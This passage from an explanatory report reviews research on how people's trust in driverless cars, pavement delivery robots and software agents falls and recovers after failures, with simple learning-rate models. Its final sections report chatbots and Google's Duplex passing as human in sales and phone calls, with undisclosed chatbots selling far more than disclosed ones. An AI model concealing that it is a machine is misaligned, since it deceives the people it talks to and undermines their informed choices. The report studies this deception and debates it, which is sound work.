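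Older participants trusted the light more than younger ones throughout, with average ratings of 5.17 and 4.29. Hensch and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to rely too much on the light, but their data support a narrower conclusion. Malfunctions reduced the older group's ratings of the light's usefulness by less than the younger group's, but the fall in trust did not differ significantly between them. Participants pressed a key when they would no longer have crossed, but the paper does not report those decisions, so it is unknown whether older people would have walked in front of the car more often. This matters because they are slower to get out of the way and more likely to be severely injured.

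The researchers suggest that older people may find it harder to keep count of malfunctions over 18 videos, so their ratings mostly reflect the more numerous videos without malfunctions. They did not test memory, and they recommend that future studies ask for ratings after every trial, which would also show whether the two age groups recover at different speeds.

### Which cue people relied on next

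After a misleading signal, a sensible pedestrian would rely less on the light and more on the car's movement. The unlit cars in Leeds allow a rough check of how much people did this. These cars braked in the same way as the lit ones, so any difference in how far people had walked by a given moment came from the light.

Before the first failure, people in the early-light group were about 2.0 metres further across after 7.5 seconds when the car was lit than when it was not. Afterwards, the difference was about 1.2 metres. In the late-light group, it fell from about 0.8 metres to 0.4. One false signal after 18 true ones thus removed roughly 40% to 50% of the head start that the light had given people. People's progress in front of unlit cars did not change, which is evidence against tiredness as an explanation.

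Trust changed in the same selective way. Ratings of unlit cars that braked stayed about the same or rose slightly, from 5.5 to 5.7 in the early-light group and from 6.3 to 6.4 in the late-light group. People apparently blamed the light and not the car. Lee and See would call this specific trust, and it is better targeted than the general loss of confidence that Holländer and colleagues saw on the ninth crossing. The difference may come from the study design, because the Leeds participants kept meeting cars with and without a light and could compare them.

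The averages hide large differences between people. According to the thesis, all five participants caught by the second failure had also been on the road at the first. They kept the habit after a virtual collision and six more lit cars that did brake.

All five belonged to the late-light group, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that an early light gives people time to wait, check that the car is slowing, and still cross sooner than they would without it, while a late light helps them only if they cross without checking. The idea is plausible and fits the early-light group's later entry into the road. But the effect was seen in only five people, the researchers devised the explanation after seeing the result, and they say the effect needs replicating.

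If the explanation is right, designers face an awkward choice. An early light saves the most time when it is accurate, and it may also help people recover better from a failure. But the first failure catches out about a third of people whether or not the light comes early, and on a real road it could be fatal.

People's accounts of which cues they used do not match what they did. After the experiment, 42 of 54 participants told Kaleefathullah that the car's speed had been important in deciding whether it was safe to cross, and 36 of 53 said the same of its braking. Only 25 of 54 gave the light the top rating. Yet at the first failure, the car kept a constant speed without braking, and a third of people walked out. Participants may have been describing how they crossed after the failures, or how they thought a careful person crosses.

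Hensch and colleagues asked people to rate their vigilance towards the light from 0 to 100. The average rose from 88 to 91 after the malfunctions, a small but statistically significant increase in ratings that were already near the maximum. People might watch the light closely because they rely on it or because they have stopped believing it, and the rating doesn't distinguish the two.

In the experiment by Holländer and colleagues, the crossings after the fault do not show whether people relied on the car's display or its movement. Everyone crossed when the green figure appeared and waited when the hand appeared, which could mean that they trusted the display again. But on those crossings the car always did what the display indicated, so people watching only its movement would have done the same. Holländer and colleagues state in their summary that malfunctions lead people to ignore the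 display, but these results do not show that.

A better test would measure when each person sets off on later trials and compare that with when the light comes on and when braking becomes visible. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend tracking people's eyes as well, in a simulator that changes the scene depending on where they look.

### Failures on real streets

The failure in these experiments is unusually clear-cut. In Leeds, the car kept its speed even when somebody was in front of it. A real AV that detected a person stepping out would normally brake, though perhaps too late. If it stopped hard close to the pedestrian, it isn't obvious whether she would think the car had failed or worked. Waymo and the father in San Francisco disagreed about this after a car stopped about four metres from his daughter.

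A working light can also mislead a pedestrian, who may think a signal meant for someone else is for her. Displays that aren't meant to signal stopping can cause a similar mistake. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?*, people repeatedly thought a car was yielding to them when it slowed with its state display on.

However, a light can mislead only people who notice it. The Leeds team made theirs brighter after some people in pilot tests overlooked it, and told all participants what it meant. In Nottingham, about 40% of the people waiting at the kerb noticed the display in time. As a rough illustration, if a false signal could mislead only those people, and did so as easily as in Leeds, about one in seven of everyone waiting would step out in front of the car. That share would grow as people got used to looking for the light.

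Failures that involve no display are harder to stage and probably more common. A car cannot appear to brake without slowing down, so it can mislead a pedestrian this way only by braking and then ceasing to brake before it has stopped. Suppose the car in the earlier table of braking distances stops braking after three seconds. It is then 12.9 metres from the pedestrian, moving at 6.7 metres per second, half its original speed, and will reach her in 1.9 seconds. It would hit her with a quarter of the energy of the Leeds car, which arrived at full speed, but she would have had three seconds of good evidence that it was going to stop.

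A pedestrian misled by a car's light can still watch its movement, but one misled by the movement can only wait for a complete stop. Even that is not enough if the car then sets off again, as the creeping car at Stanford did. People might therefore lose more confidence after a misleading movement than after a misleading light, and lose it in the car as a whole. In a study by Luo and colleagues, some participants who encountered a hesitating car suspected a system error, which points in this direction, although that car always stopped in the end.

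The laboratory experiments also leave out the time that passes between encounters. The participants in Leeds met the next car as soon as they had answered three questions, and another six accurate signals followed within minutes. A resident frightened by a robotaxi on Monday may not meet another until Thursday, and may tell friends about it in the meantime. Hensch and colleagues cite an experiment by Faas and colleagues in which trust in a display rose steadily over three sessions spread across three weeks, and a later one by the same group in which a single malfunction lowered trust only temporarily. Combining the two designs, with a failure in one session and a return visit a week later, would show whether trust recovered quickly in these experiments because of the good encounters that followed or because the surprise faded.

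## How fast expectations change

A person's trust in an autonomous agent can recover after a failure because later good encounters outweigh it, or because she decides the failure was a special case. If good encounters outweighed it, she is likely to treat the next self-driving car like any other, but if she saw it as a special case, she is likely to become wary as soon as something reminds her of it.

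A learning rate is the share of the gap between expectation and outcome that one experience closes. If a pedestrian thinks there is a 60% chance that a car will give way, and raises her estimate to 80% when it does, she has closed half the gap to 100%, so her learning rate is 0.5.

### Three rules of updating

Suppose a pedestrian meets twelve driverless cars. The first eight give way to her, the ninth does not, and the last three do. Her expectation, E, is how likely she thinks the next car is to give way.

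If she counts outcomes, then

E = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

where s is the number of cars that have given way and f the number that have not. The extra 1 and 2 represent her opinion before the first encounter, when every level of reliability seems equally likely and E is 0.5. Statisticians describe her uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a curve that narrows as evidence builds up. Her learning rate therefore falls with experience, from one-third at the first encounter to one-eleventh at the ninth.

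If she has a fixed learning rate, α, she closes the same share of the gap every time:

new E = E + α (outcome − E)

The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists use to describe how animals learn that a tone predicts a shock, can also describe how a person's expectation that an autonomous car will give way changes. After each encounter, the expectation moves toward the outcome by a fraction α of the difference between them. The outcome is 1 if the car gives way and 0 if it does not. With α = 0.5, the influence of an encounter halves with each one that follows.

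She may also treat the failure as a separate kind of event, with its own expectation. Suppose that the ninth car failed beside roadworks. At each later crossing,

E = q E₁ + (1 − q) E₂

where E₁ is what she expects in situations like the one that went wrong, E₂ is what she expects everywhere else, and q is how likely she thinks it, from signs such as roadworks, that the old trouble is back. Psychologists call these kinds of situation latent causes. *The computational nature of memory modification* presents a theory of this type, in which an animal infers a new cause when the ones it knows predict events badly.

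| | Start | After 8 good encounters | After the failure | After 3 more good encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Fixed rate of 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Separate event, at an ordinary crossing | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Separate event, beside roadworks | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last two rows assume that she counts outcomes within each kind of situation and always knows which kind she is in.

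Whether she files the failure separately depends on how badly she predicted it and how unusual the surroundings were. Suppose she starts by thinking the ninth encounter eight times as likely to be ordinary as to be something new. Her first eight encounters included no failures and no roadworks, so she gives each a chance of 0.1 at an ordinary encounter. She knows nothing about a new kind of encounter, so there she gives each a chance of 0.5. The odds that this was something new are then

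1/8 × 0.5/0.1 × 0.5/0.1 ≈ 3 to 1

Without the roadworks, the odds would be only about 0.35 to 1, and she would be more likely to hold the failure against driverless cars in general.

### Telling the rules apart

A counting learner with a long good record loses little trust after one failure but regains it slowly. In the example, she would need nine good encounters in a row to return to 0.90. A fixed-rate learner falls to 0.50 after one failure, whether she has had eight good encounters or eight hundred, and three more good encounters take her back above 0.90. A separate-event learner keeps her general expectation and becomes wary only when she sees similar signs again.

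Over a few encounters, a learner with a low fixed rate can look like a counting learner. With α = 0.1, the expectation in the example goes from 0.78 to 0.71 and back to 0.79. Researchers could tell the two apart by staging the failure after a much longer good record, which would make the drop smaller for the counting learner but not for the fixed-rate learner.

Trust ratings are less useful for distinguishing fixed-rate learners from separate-event learners. People tend to rate the car that has just passed, so a separate-event learner may give a low score after the failure and a high one after the next ordinary encounter. Her ratings then fall and recover like a fixed-rate learner's, although her general expectation never changed. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to bring back the roadworks once the ratings had recovered. A fixed-rate learner would then expect 0.94 and a separate-event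 learner 0.33. In the failure trials that Kaleefathullah and colleagues ran in Leeds, nothing like the roadworks marked the faulty car, so the quick recovery in ratings is compatible with both kinds of learning.

A short series of ratings rarely identifies the rule a person follows when revising expectations. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each worked with an AI on 30 problems, ten in each of three subjects. After every problem, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated the chance that it would be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of cases. When it did change, it moved by roughly a fifth of the gap between the participant's belief and the outcome.

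The team compared 18 possible rules on these ten-problem series. The rule that most often fitted best, in 233 of 656 series, was that the rating never changes. They then simulated people who followed a known rule to check whether their method would identify it. It did so 60% of the time for the rule of no change, but at most 16% of the time for four of the seven rules they tested. People whose ratings don't change may also have learned something, since they may round their answers or not bother to report a small change.

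Animal experiments offer more direct evidence that a new experience can be stored separately from an old expectation instead of revising it. An animal that has learned to fear a tone followed by a shock gradually stops reacting when the shocks stop, but the fear often comes back later. In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, researchers made the shocks steadily rarer instead of stopping them at once, and the fear did not return in the same way. They proposed that an animal treats an abrupt change as a new situation and keeps the old lesson intact, while a gradual change revises it. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* reports supporting evidence from rats whose shocks became weaker step by step.

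*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* describes a way of erasing a memory that latent-cause models fail to explain. Applying any of this work to pedestrians is also a large extrapolation, since a near miss is a single event and a rat learns from many shocks.

### How trust moved in experiments

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an early study of how trust changes from trial to trial. They had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with automatic controllers, introduced faults, and asked them to rate their trust. According to Lee and See, trust fell after a temporary fault and then recovered. When a fault persisted, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. The abstract of Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence,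 and operators' adaptation to automation*, also describes effects spread over several trials.

Lee and Moray summarised the changes in an equation, which Raeth and Reising (1998) reproduce in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*. In slightly rounded form, it is

T = 0.57 T′ − 0.74 F + 0.30 F′ + 0.062 P − 0.013 P′

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4, and P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. The dashes mark values from the previous trial.

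If performance holds steady, a fault of size 4 that lasts one trial leaves trust 3.0 points lower in that trial, 0.5 lower in the next and 0.3 lower in the one after. If the fault persists, the loss grows from 3.0 points to 3.5 in the second trial and levels off at about 4.1. Real losses would be larger, because faults also tend to reduce performance.

The coefficient of 0.57 on the previous trial's trust (T′) means that a little over half of that trust carries over, much as it would with a fixed learning rate of 0.43. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding older trials did not improve the fit. This does not show that operators forgot those trials, because T′ already includes their effects. Trust fell only for the faulty controller, so operators must have kept a separate expectation for each controller rather than a single one.

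Psychologists in Germany measured the trust of people supervising a simulated self-driving car on a motorway. In the first of two experiments, 31 people rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking. Halfway through the drive, 16 of them experienced a malfunction in which the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 after the malfunction, then rose to 5.74 after the next successful overtaking. By the end of the drive, their trust did not differ significantly from that of the people who had seen no malfunction.

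These three averages fit more than one rule. A fixed-rate learner with α = 0.35 would produce all three if she treated a safe stop as a middling experience, worth about 3.9 on the scale, and a successful overtaking as worth 7. A separate-event learner whose general trust stayed constant could also produce them. Counting fits less well because it predicts a less complete recovery after one success.

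In the second experiment, with 47 people, the researchers warned about half of them that glare could confuse the sensors and had them experience a roadside stop during practice. When the malfunction came, trust barely changed among the 12 prepared people (5.75 to 5.67). Among the 11 unprepared people, it fell from 5.60 to 5.13, then recovered. The warning did not significantly lower trust at the start. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers tested each one separately for a dip. People in the first experiment had also experienced a malfunction during practice, but without an explanation, and their trust still dipped later. Knowing why a malfunction happens may therefore matter more than having experienced one.

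Averages can hide people who do not follow any of the rules. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) fitted a model to each of 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. The drones searched for threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model is a version of counting in which successes and failures can have different weights:

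T = (a + w₁s) / (a + b + w₁s + w₂f)

Here a and b represent the person's initial attitude, w₁ is the weight of a success and w₂ is the weight of a failure. The model's predictions were off by 0.072 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. Using each person's own ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that helped the model make these predictions.

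Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. One type behaved roughly as the model predicted. The trust ratings of the "oscillators" swung up and down, and the four "disbelievers" almost always gave ratings near the bottom of the scale, whatever the drones did. A learning rate can't describe the disbelievers, and a city presumably has some pedestrians who are equally unmoved by what robotaxis do.

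### Whether failures weigh more than successes

Researchers often report that people lose trust faster than they gain it. Lee and See conclude that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to determine how much people trust it, and for most of Guo and Yang's participants, a failure weighed more than a success. Guo and Yang use a ratio of 2.5 to 1 in an illustration. With that ratio, the counting learner's estimate in the twelve-encounter example drops from 0.90 to 0.72 after the failure and then recovers to 0.77, instead of dropping to 0.82 and recovering to 0.86 as it does with equal weights.

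Trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success, even when a person gives both the same weight. For example, a counting learner with an expectation of 0.90 would lower it by 0.082 after a failure but raise it by only 0.009 after a success. The changes differ because 0.90 is much closer to 1 than to 0.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 when it delivered materials successfully, then dropped to 57.0 when it failed. The fall was nearly twice the rise, but if the scale runs from 0 to 100, the rise covered 32% of the distance to the top and the fall only 25% of the distance to the bottom. The robot also showed a happy face after succeeding, which may have added to the rise.

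Other recent work suggests that the balance depends on the task. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people predict over 50 trials whether an AI was right, using only how confident it claimed to be. Some people saw an overconfident AI, some an underconfident one, and others a reversed one, whose high confidence meant that it was probably wrong. They fitted separate learning rates for trials when the AI was right and trials when it was wrong, and found that people learned most from whichever errors were most informative. Prediction accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI. With the reversed AI it rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never really learned the pattern.

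Giving failures more weight than successes is reasonable when a machine rarely fails. Suppose a sound car gives way to pedestrians 99.9% of the time and a defective one 99%. The defective car fails ten times as often, so one failure multiplies the odds that a car is defective by ten. Both cars almost always give way, so a pedestrian would need to see about 254 successes to cancel one failure. By this standard, people whose trust returns after one or two good encounters are recovering too fast, unless they have good reason to think the failure was a special case.

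People who give too much weight to failures undertrust machines, mainly mediocre ones. In Guo and Yang's model, if failures weigh 2.5 times as much as successes, trust in a machine that works 90% of the time settles at 0.78. Trust in one that works 99.9% of the time settles at 0.9975, close to its actual reliability.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) models each person's trust as either high or low. A successful delivery always preserved high trust, but it turned low trust into high only 21% of the time. At that rate, three successes in a row would restore high trust in about half of the people who had low trust.

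### Early, late and serious failures

Whether an early failure does more harm than a later one depends on the rule the learner uses. Under counting, a failure has the largest immediate effect at the first encounter, but after twelve encounters the learner's expectation is 0.86 no matter when the failure happened. Under a fixed rate of 0.5, a failure at the first encounter has almost no effect by the twelfth, and recent failures matter most.

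Lee and See report from earlier research that a bad start has a lasting effect, which neither rule explains. People trusted a system less if it began unreliable and improved than if it began reliable and got worse, possibly because people who distrust a system stop using it and so do not see it improve. In the simulated plant, operators who switched to manual control could no longer watch the automatic controller work, which may be why trust did not fully recover when the controller did.

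Other evidence on timing is mixed. Guo and Yang observed that most people's trust varied at first and then settled, as counting predicts. Biswas and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern, with people changing their ratings on about 37% of the first three trials and roughly 30% of later ones. When the robot with facial expressions failed at a second task, trust fell by 20.1 points, slightly more than the first time, whereas counting predicts a smaller fall. However, the tasks differed, and the robot had apologised in between.

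The severity of failures has a clearer effect. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to pick a piece up because its gripper had not closed fully. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a scale from 1 to 7 after the first failure, and did not differ significantly between the second and third failures. Participants gave no ratings after the successful puzzles, so the study did not measure how far trust recovered before the next failure.

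Participants ranked freezing as the least serious failure, and it reduced their trust in the robot the least. The seriousness of the previous failure also affected trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues argue that a serious failure reduces trust most after a mild one, because people have come to expect only small problems. This is plausible, but their test for this interaction was not significant.

One study compared people who saw a robot fail the same way three times with people who saw it fail in three different ways. After the second failure, those who had seen different failures thought the robot was less intelligent, perhaps because a repeated fault seems confined to one part of it. The difference disappeared after the third failure, and trust did not differ significantly at any point. Lee and See cite stronger evidence that predictability matters, from an earlier experiment in which a small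 fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. By that reasoning, a robotaxi that always stops too far forward might lose less trust than one that does so occasionally.

### What changes for a bystander

Most of these participants were using the machine, knew that it might fail, and learned the outcome at once. Guo and Yang's participants completed 100 trials in about an hour, which the researchers list as a limitation. A pedestrian might need months to encounter as many robotaxis, is not asked to rate them, and may not remember most of them.

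A pedestrian's learning rule could affect her safety. In the crosswalk game, stepping out in front of a car is worth the risk if the chance that it will stop is above 99.8%. A pedestrian with a fixed learning rate of 0.5 passes that threshold after eight good encounters, while one who counts outcomes needs 499. The fixed-rate pedestrian would become cautious after a failure, but if one car in 1,000 fails to give way, only about 18% of people will have seen a failure after 200 encounters.

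Some failures also go unnoticed. If cars fail to detect a pedestrian at three crossings in 1,000, but she is already out of the car's path at two of the three, she notices only one failure. Even if she counts carefully, she will estimate the failure rate at a third of its true value. She may also mistake stops made for other reasons for yielding, which would lower her estimate further. A pedestrian who lets every driverless car pass, like the plant operator who has switched to manual control, doesn't learn whether her distrust is justified, so it may last.

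Frightened bystanders also rarely get an explanation. In the puzzle experiment, people trusted the robot more after the two serious kinds of failure if it acknowledged that something had gone wrong. A robotaxi that brakes late usually drives off without acknowledging anything, and the pedestrian has to guess whether the cause was low sun, a bad sensor or bad software.

The long intervals between encounters may matter too. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes how a fear that treatment has reduced can return over time, in a new place, or after the person experiences the frightening event again. If pedestrians learn in a similar way, someone who has relaxed around robotaxis at home might become wary again in another city or after a news report of a crash. The experiments on machines mostly lasted about an hour, so they could not have detected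 this.

The rules also give different results when an operator changes its software. Suppose a resident has met 200 cars that all gave way, and an update then makes them give way four times in five. If she counts every encounter equally, she needs about 192 new ones to bring her expectation down to 0.90. With a fixed rate of 0.5, she adjusts within a few encounters, but her expectation keeps swinging after each surprise. If she realises that the cars have changed and starts a new count, 20 encounters bring her to about 0.77, close to the true 0.80. Marc Schreiber seems to have done something like this after one Waymo surprised him. If the cars had changed gradually, he might have taken much longer to notice.

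## Delivery robots and software agents

The robots that deliver takeaway meals along pavements are usually knee-high and travel at little more than walking pace. Misjudging one risks a bruise or a fall, while misjudging an email from a software agent risks time or money. The crosswalk game treats a collision with a car as 1,000 times as bad as a moment's delay, so stepping out is worthwhile only if the car stops more than 99.8% of the time. If a collision were only 20 times as bad, the threshold would drop to about 90%. People should therefore hold their course more readily in front of a delivery robot than in front of a car, but field studies mostly find that they step aside for the robots.

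### Who gives way on the pavement

Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, analysed about 12 hours of video of delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton. Most passers-by barely looked at the robots but quietly made room for them. Two people walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. A restaurant worker pulled in his trolley and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone.

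People in Seoul also consistently gave way to delivery robots, even after the novelty had worn off. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two districts where robots had been working for more than a year. The robots rarely gave way, and instead sounded a car horn or played a polite voice asking people to let them pass. Cheon and Shin describe these findings as partial because their paper is mainly about their method of walking alongside robots.

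Pedestrians who give way to a robot are not necessarily afraid of it. A sidestep takes a fraction of a second, so it can be sensible even if the robot would probably have stopped. Pedestrians also step aside for one another, though robots seldom step aside for them. Pelikan and colleagues warn that "accommodation does not imply acceptance", so footage of people calmly making room is poor evidence that they trust the robots or want them there.

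When robots do yield, people can quickly learn to expect it. In a 2021 pilot in Pittsburgh, the robots stopped when anyone came close and waited for the person to move. Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, interviewed a woman in a wheelchair who had just met one on a crossing. She described this rule accurately and rated the robots 5 out of 5 for safety. This is one person's account, but she based her prediction on the robot's movement alone, as most pedestrians do with cars.

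A robot's stops are harder to interpret than a car's. A stationary robot may be yielding, stuck, or unable to find a way round scaffolding. In one of the British videos, a robot braked abruptly at markings on the ground, with nothing in its way, and a pedestrian walking behind it almost tripped. In another, a window cleaner stood aside for a robot, which then slowed down, where a person would probably have hurried through. The cleaner said "hurry up" and nudged it with a foot. *Robots Among Us*, an observational study, adds that eye contact and body language are useless with robots, which leaves people unsure how a robot will move next.

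Many people don't see the robot in time to read anything. In the busier Seoul district, which has about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, people walked fast with their eyes forward and often avoided a robot only at the last moment. Cyclists have even less time. In *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists*, Gehrke and colleagues (2023) recorded encounters on an Arizona campus and measured the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. According to Weinberg and colleagues, many encounters came close to a collision, and the problem was slightly worse for cyclists.

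### Helping, blocking and guessing

In 2020, Rosenthal-von der Pütten called for research on people who merely happen to be near a robot. *Incidental encounters with robots* (2022) provides such research, reporting on more than 300 of these encounters outdoors. The researchers used breaching experiments, in which they deliberately broke an unspoken social rule to see how people made sense of it.

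In the Pittsburgh study, people guessed at what they couldn't observe. Weinberg and colleagues watched the robots for 25 hours and interviewed eight people. Passers-by wondered who owned the robots and whether somebody was steering them, and one painter had heard, wrongly, that they carried post. A builder complained that a robot had gone up and down the street all day without making a delivery. He may well have been right, because the operator, Kiwibot, had simulated 1,400 of the 1,409 orders to create more encounters. Each robot had a code on top that linked to an explanation, but the researchers never saw anyone scan it.

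People could often tell from a robot's movement that it was stuck. One robot approached a vacuum hose lying across the pavement, turned back and tried again several times. A woman watching concluded that it couldn't get through, and on another attempt a construction worker lifted the hose for it. Others photographed a stuck robot and walked on. These anecdotes don't show how often people help, but the figure from *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, about one passer-by in 450, suggests that helpers are rare.

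Messages seemed to encourage people to help. When a robot fell into a gap beside the pavement, it sounded a siren and its screen read "HELP ME". A woman on the phone walked straight over and pushed it out with her foot. People at Nottingham mostly overlooked the displays on a moving car, but this robot was stationary, its siren drew attention to the screen, and the text conveyed a request that movement could express only vaguely. One objection to designing robots this way is that delivery companies get free labour. Weinberg and colleagues describe comments making this complaint in Estonia, where pedestrians had freed robots from snow.

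The robots' caution also made them easy to block. A mother and four children gathered round one, which stopped, and the smallest child asked why. Two boys pushed a different robot about and then stood in front of another. Because the robots always stop, a curious child can learn immediately how they respond. Operators and residents reported 17 incidents during the pilot, including seven people kicking a robot, three tipping one over or throwing it into a skip, and three cases of vandalism. These hostile acts occurred about once per 110 delivery trips. The rate per encounter must be far lower, since a robot passes many people on each trip, although some incidents probably went unreported.

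One person's reaction to a robot can also put bystanders at risk. One woman stepped into the road to keep her barking dogs away from a robot, and a cyclist had to swerve round her. Studies that record only the person nearest the robot would miss this kind of risk.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics together run about 100 delivery robots in Chicago. Josh Robertson, who started a petition to pause the scheme, was pleased to see them at first because he is a Star Wars fan, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. Then one came towards his family with its headlights on, and "we instinctively got out of its way", as people do when a vehicle comes at them in their lane. He had applied an expectation about cars to a machine with a tiny fraction of a car's energy. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want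 to pause delivery robots* (2025) reported that by December 2025 some residents were tiring of the "cute boxes on wheels".

The most common complaint was that the robots blocked people's way. Stopping is usually the safe choice when a car's software is uncertain about a pedestrian, but a robot that stops in the middle of a pavement can leave a wheelchair user with no way past. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reported that a runner filmed several Coco robots blocking a pavement in September 2026. Some robots have also hurt people. Anthony Jonas turned a corner, stumbled over one and needed stitches after his eyelid hit the flag meant to make the robot visible.

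Blind pedestrians cannot see the visual cues that sighted people use. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Coco, which has roughly 1,000 robots in the United States and Europe, had begun sending the obstacle data they collect to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. This could give blind pedestrians information that a robot's lights and screens cannot.

Failures do not seem to have created the opposition. In a survey by Alderman Daniel La Spata, 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with letting the robots expand further in his ward, according to 1st Ward Newsletter's *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026). The newsletter came out on 10 February, before the robots' most publicised crashes in March, when two of them hit bus shelters within three days. The percentage probably overstates hostility in the ward, because the roughly 500 respondents (according to Futurism's *You've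 Been Served*) chose to take part.

The two crashes looked alike but had different causes. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. Serve's robot went through the glass after three sensors failed at once. Coco attributed its crash to dull light and to a remote operator, who had decided to steer round a post by going through the shelter. La Spata counted the crashes together, telling Government Technology that "two in seven days is not great". That is a fair way for a city to judge a scheme, since residents bear the consequences of every crash, but a poor way to predict how the next robot will behave, because one crash was evidence about sensors and the other about a person's judgement.

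A bystander can rarely tell whether a delivery robot is driving itself or being piloted remotely, because its shape doesn't show which is happening. Coco has relied on remote pilots, while Serve's robots routinely drive themselves. In the hidden-driver studies, people credited software with a human's driving, and anyone who assumes that a remotely piloted robot is autonomous makes the same mistake. The city council in Glendale, California, also wanted to know who was operating the robots and how they affected residents, and it voted 3–2 for a moratorium until it could learn more, according to Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*.

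### Cues without a body

A software agent has no speed, distance or braking to observe, so models of looming and gap acceptance do not apply, and people have to rely on other evidence.

| What the person wants to know | Car | Delivery robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a machine in control? | Empty seat, company name | Shape, though a remote pilot may be steering | Disclosure, voice, wording, speed of reply |
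| What will it do next? | Speed, braking, perhaps a display | Movement, often abrupt | What it says, and whether it has kept its word before |
| Whom does it act for? | Passenger and operator | Customer and operator | The person or firm it names |

People used to be able to recognize a machine by its voice, but Google's Duplex, a telephone assistant that books restaurant tables, imitated the "ums" and "ahs" of human speech, and the people it called could mistake it for a person. Wording is also weak evidence of whether a person or a software agent sent a message, because people use AI to polish their own messages.

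A fast reply is stronger evidence that the sender is an agent if agents can reply without their users' approval. Suppose that one in five messages to a shop comes from an agent, and that agents answer within a minute 80% of the time and people 5% of the time. The chance that a sender who answers within a minute is an agent is then 80%. If agents have to wait for approval and answer that fast only 20% of the time, the chance is 50%.

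### Experiments on disclosure

The plainest cue is a statement that the speaker is a machine. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, tested this with tightly scripted sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, made by either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%, which implies that a disclosed chatbot sold roughly as much as an inexperienced worker.

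Once customers learned this one fact, that the caller was a chatbot, they were curter, ended calls sooner and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The negative effect was smaller for people with experience of AI and when disclosure came late. According to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, some customers were not told, while others were told at the start or later. Late disclosure protects sales because customers have already judged the conversation, so it also does little to help them decide how far to rely on the caller. A fall in purchases does not show that customers trusted the chatbot too little. A customer may reasonably take a human caller's time as a sign that the offer was meant for her, and she may find it easier to refuse a machine.

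*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that separated the effect of a partner's behaviour from the effect of being told that the partner was a person or a bot. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. About half played with a person and half with a bot that rewarded cooperation, forgave some lapses and punished persistent betrayal. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and others the opposite.

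Participants cooperated slightly more with bots (46%) than with people (41%). But those who believed their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, whether or not it was one, and the gap lasted through all 50 rounds. In the second round, believing the partner was human raised cooperation about half as much as seeing the partner cooperate in the first round. Telling another 190 participants in advance that people do better if they treat the bot as human made no difference.

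This looks like an expectation that experience cannot change, but there are two other explanations. The first is that the bot became less likely to try for mutual cooperation after people betrayed it, which partly justified wary players' expectations. The second is that people may have expected cooperation and exploited it, as they did in the games run by Karpus and colleagues. Cooperation rates alone cannot show whether people predicted the bot's behavior wrongly or felt no guilt about exploiting it.

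The results raise the question of whether machines should be allowed to pass as human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine cannot ask for permission case by case, because asking would reveal what it is. People would have to agree on a policy beforehand. Brent Mittelstadt, who studies the ethics of AI, told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped people would have a default right to know, in most situations, that they are dealing with a machine. Such a right would also help people learn about machines, since they cannot learn anything about them from an encounter if they don't know a machine is involved.

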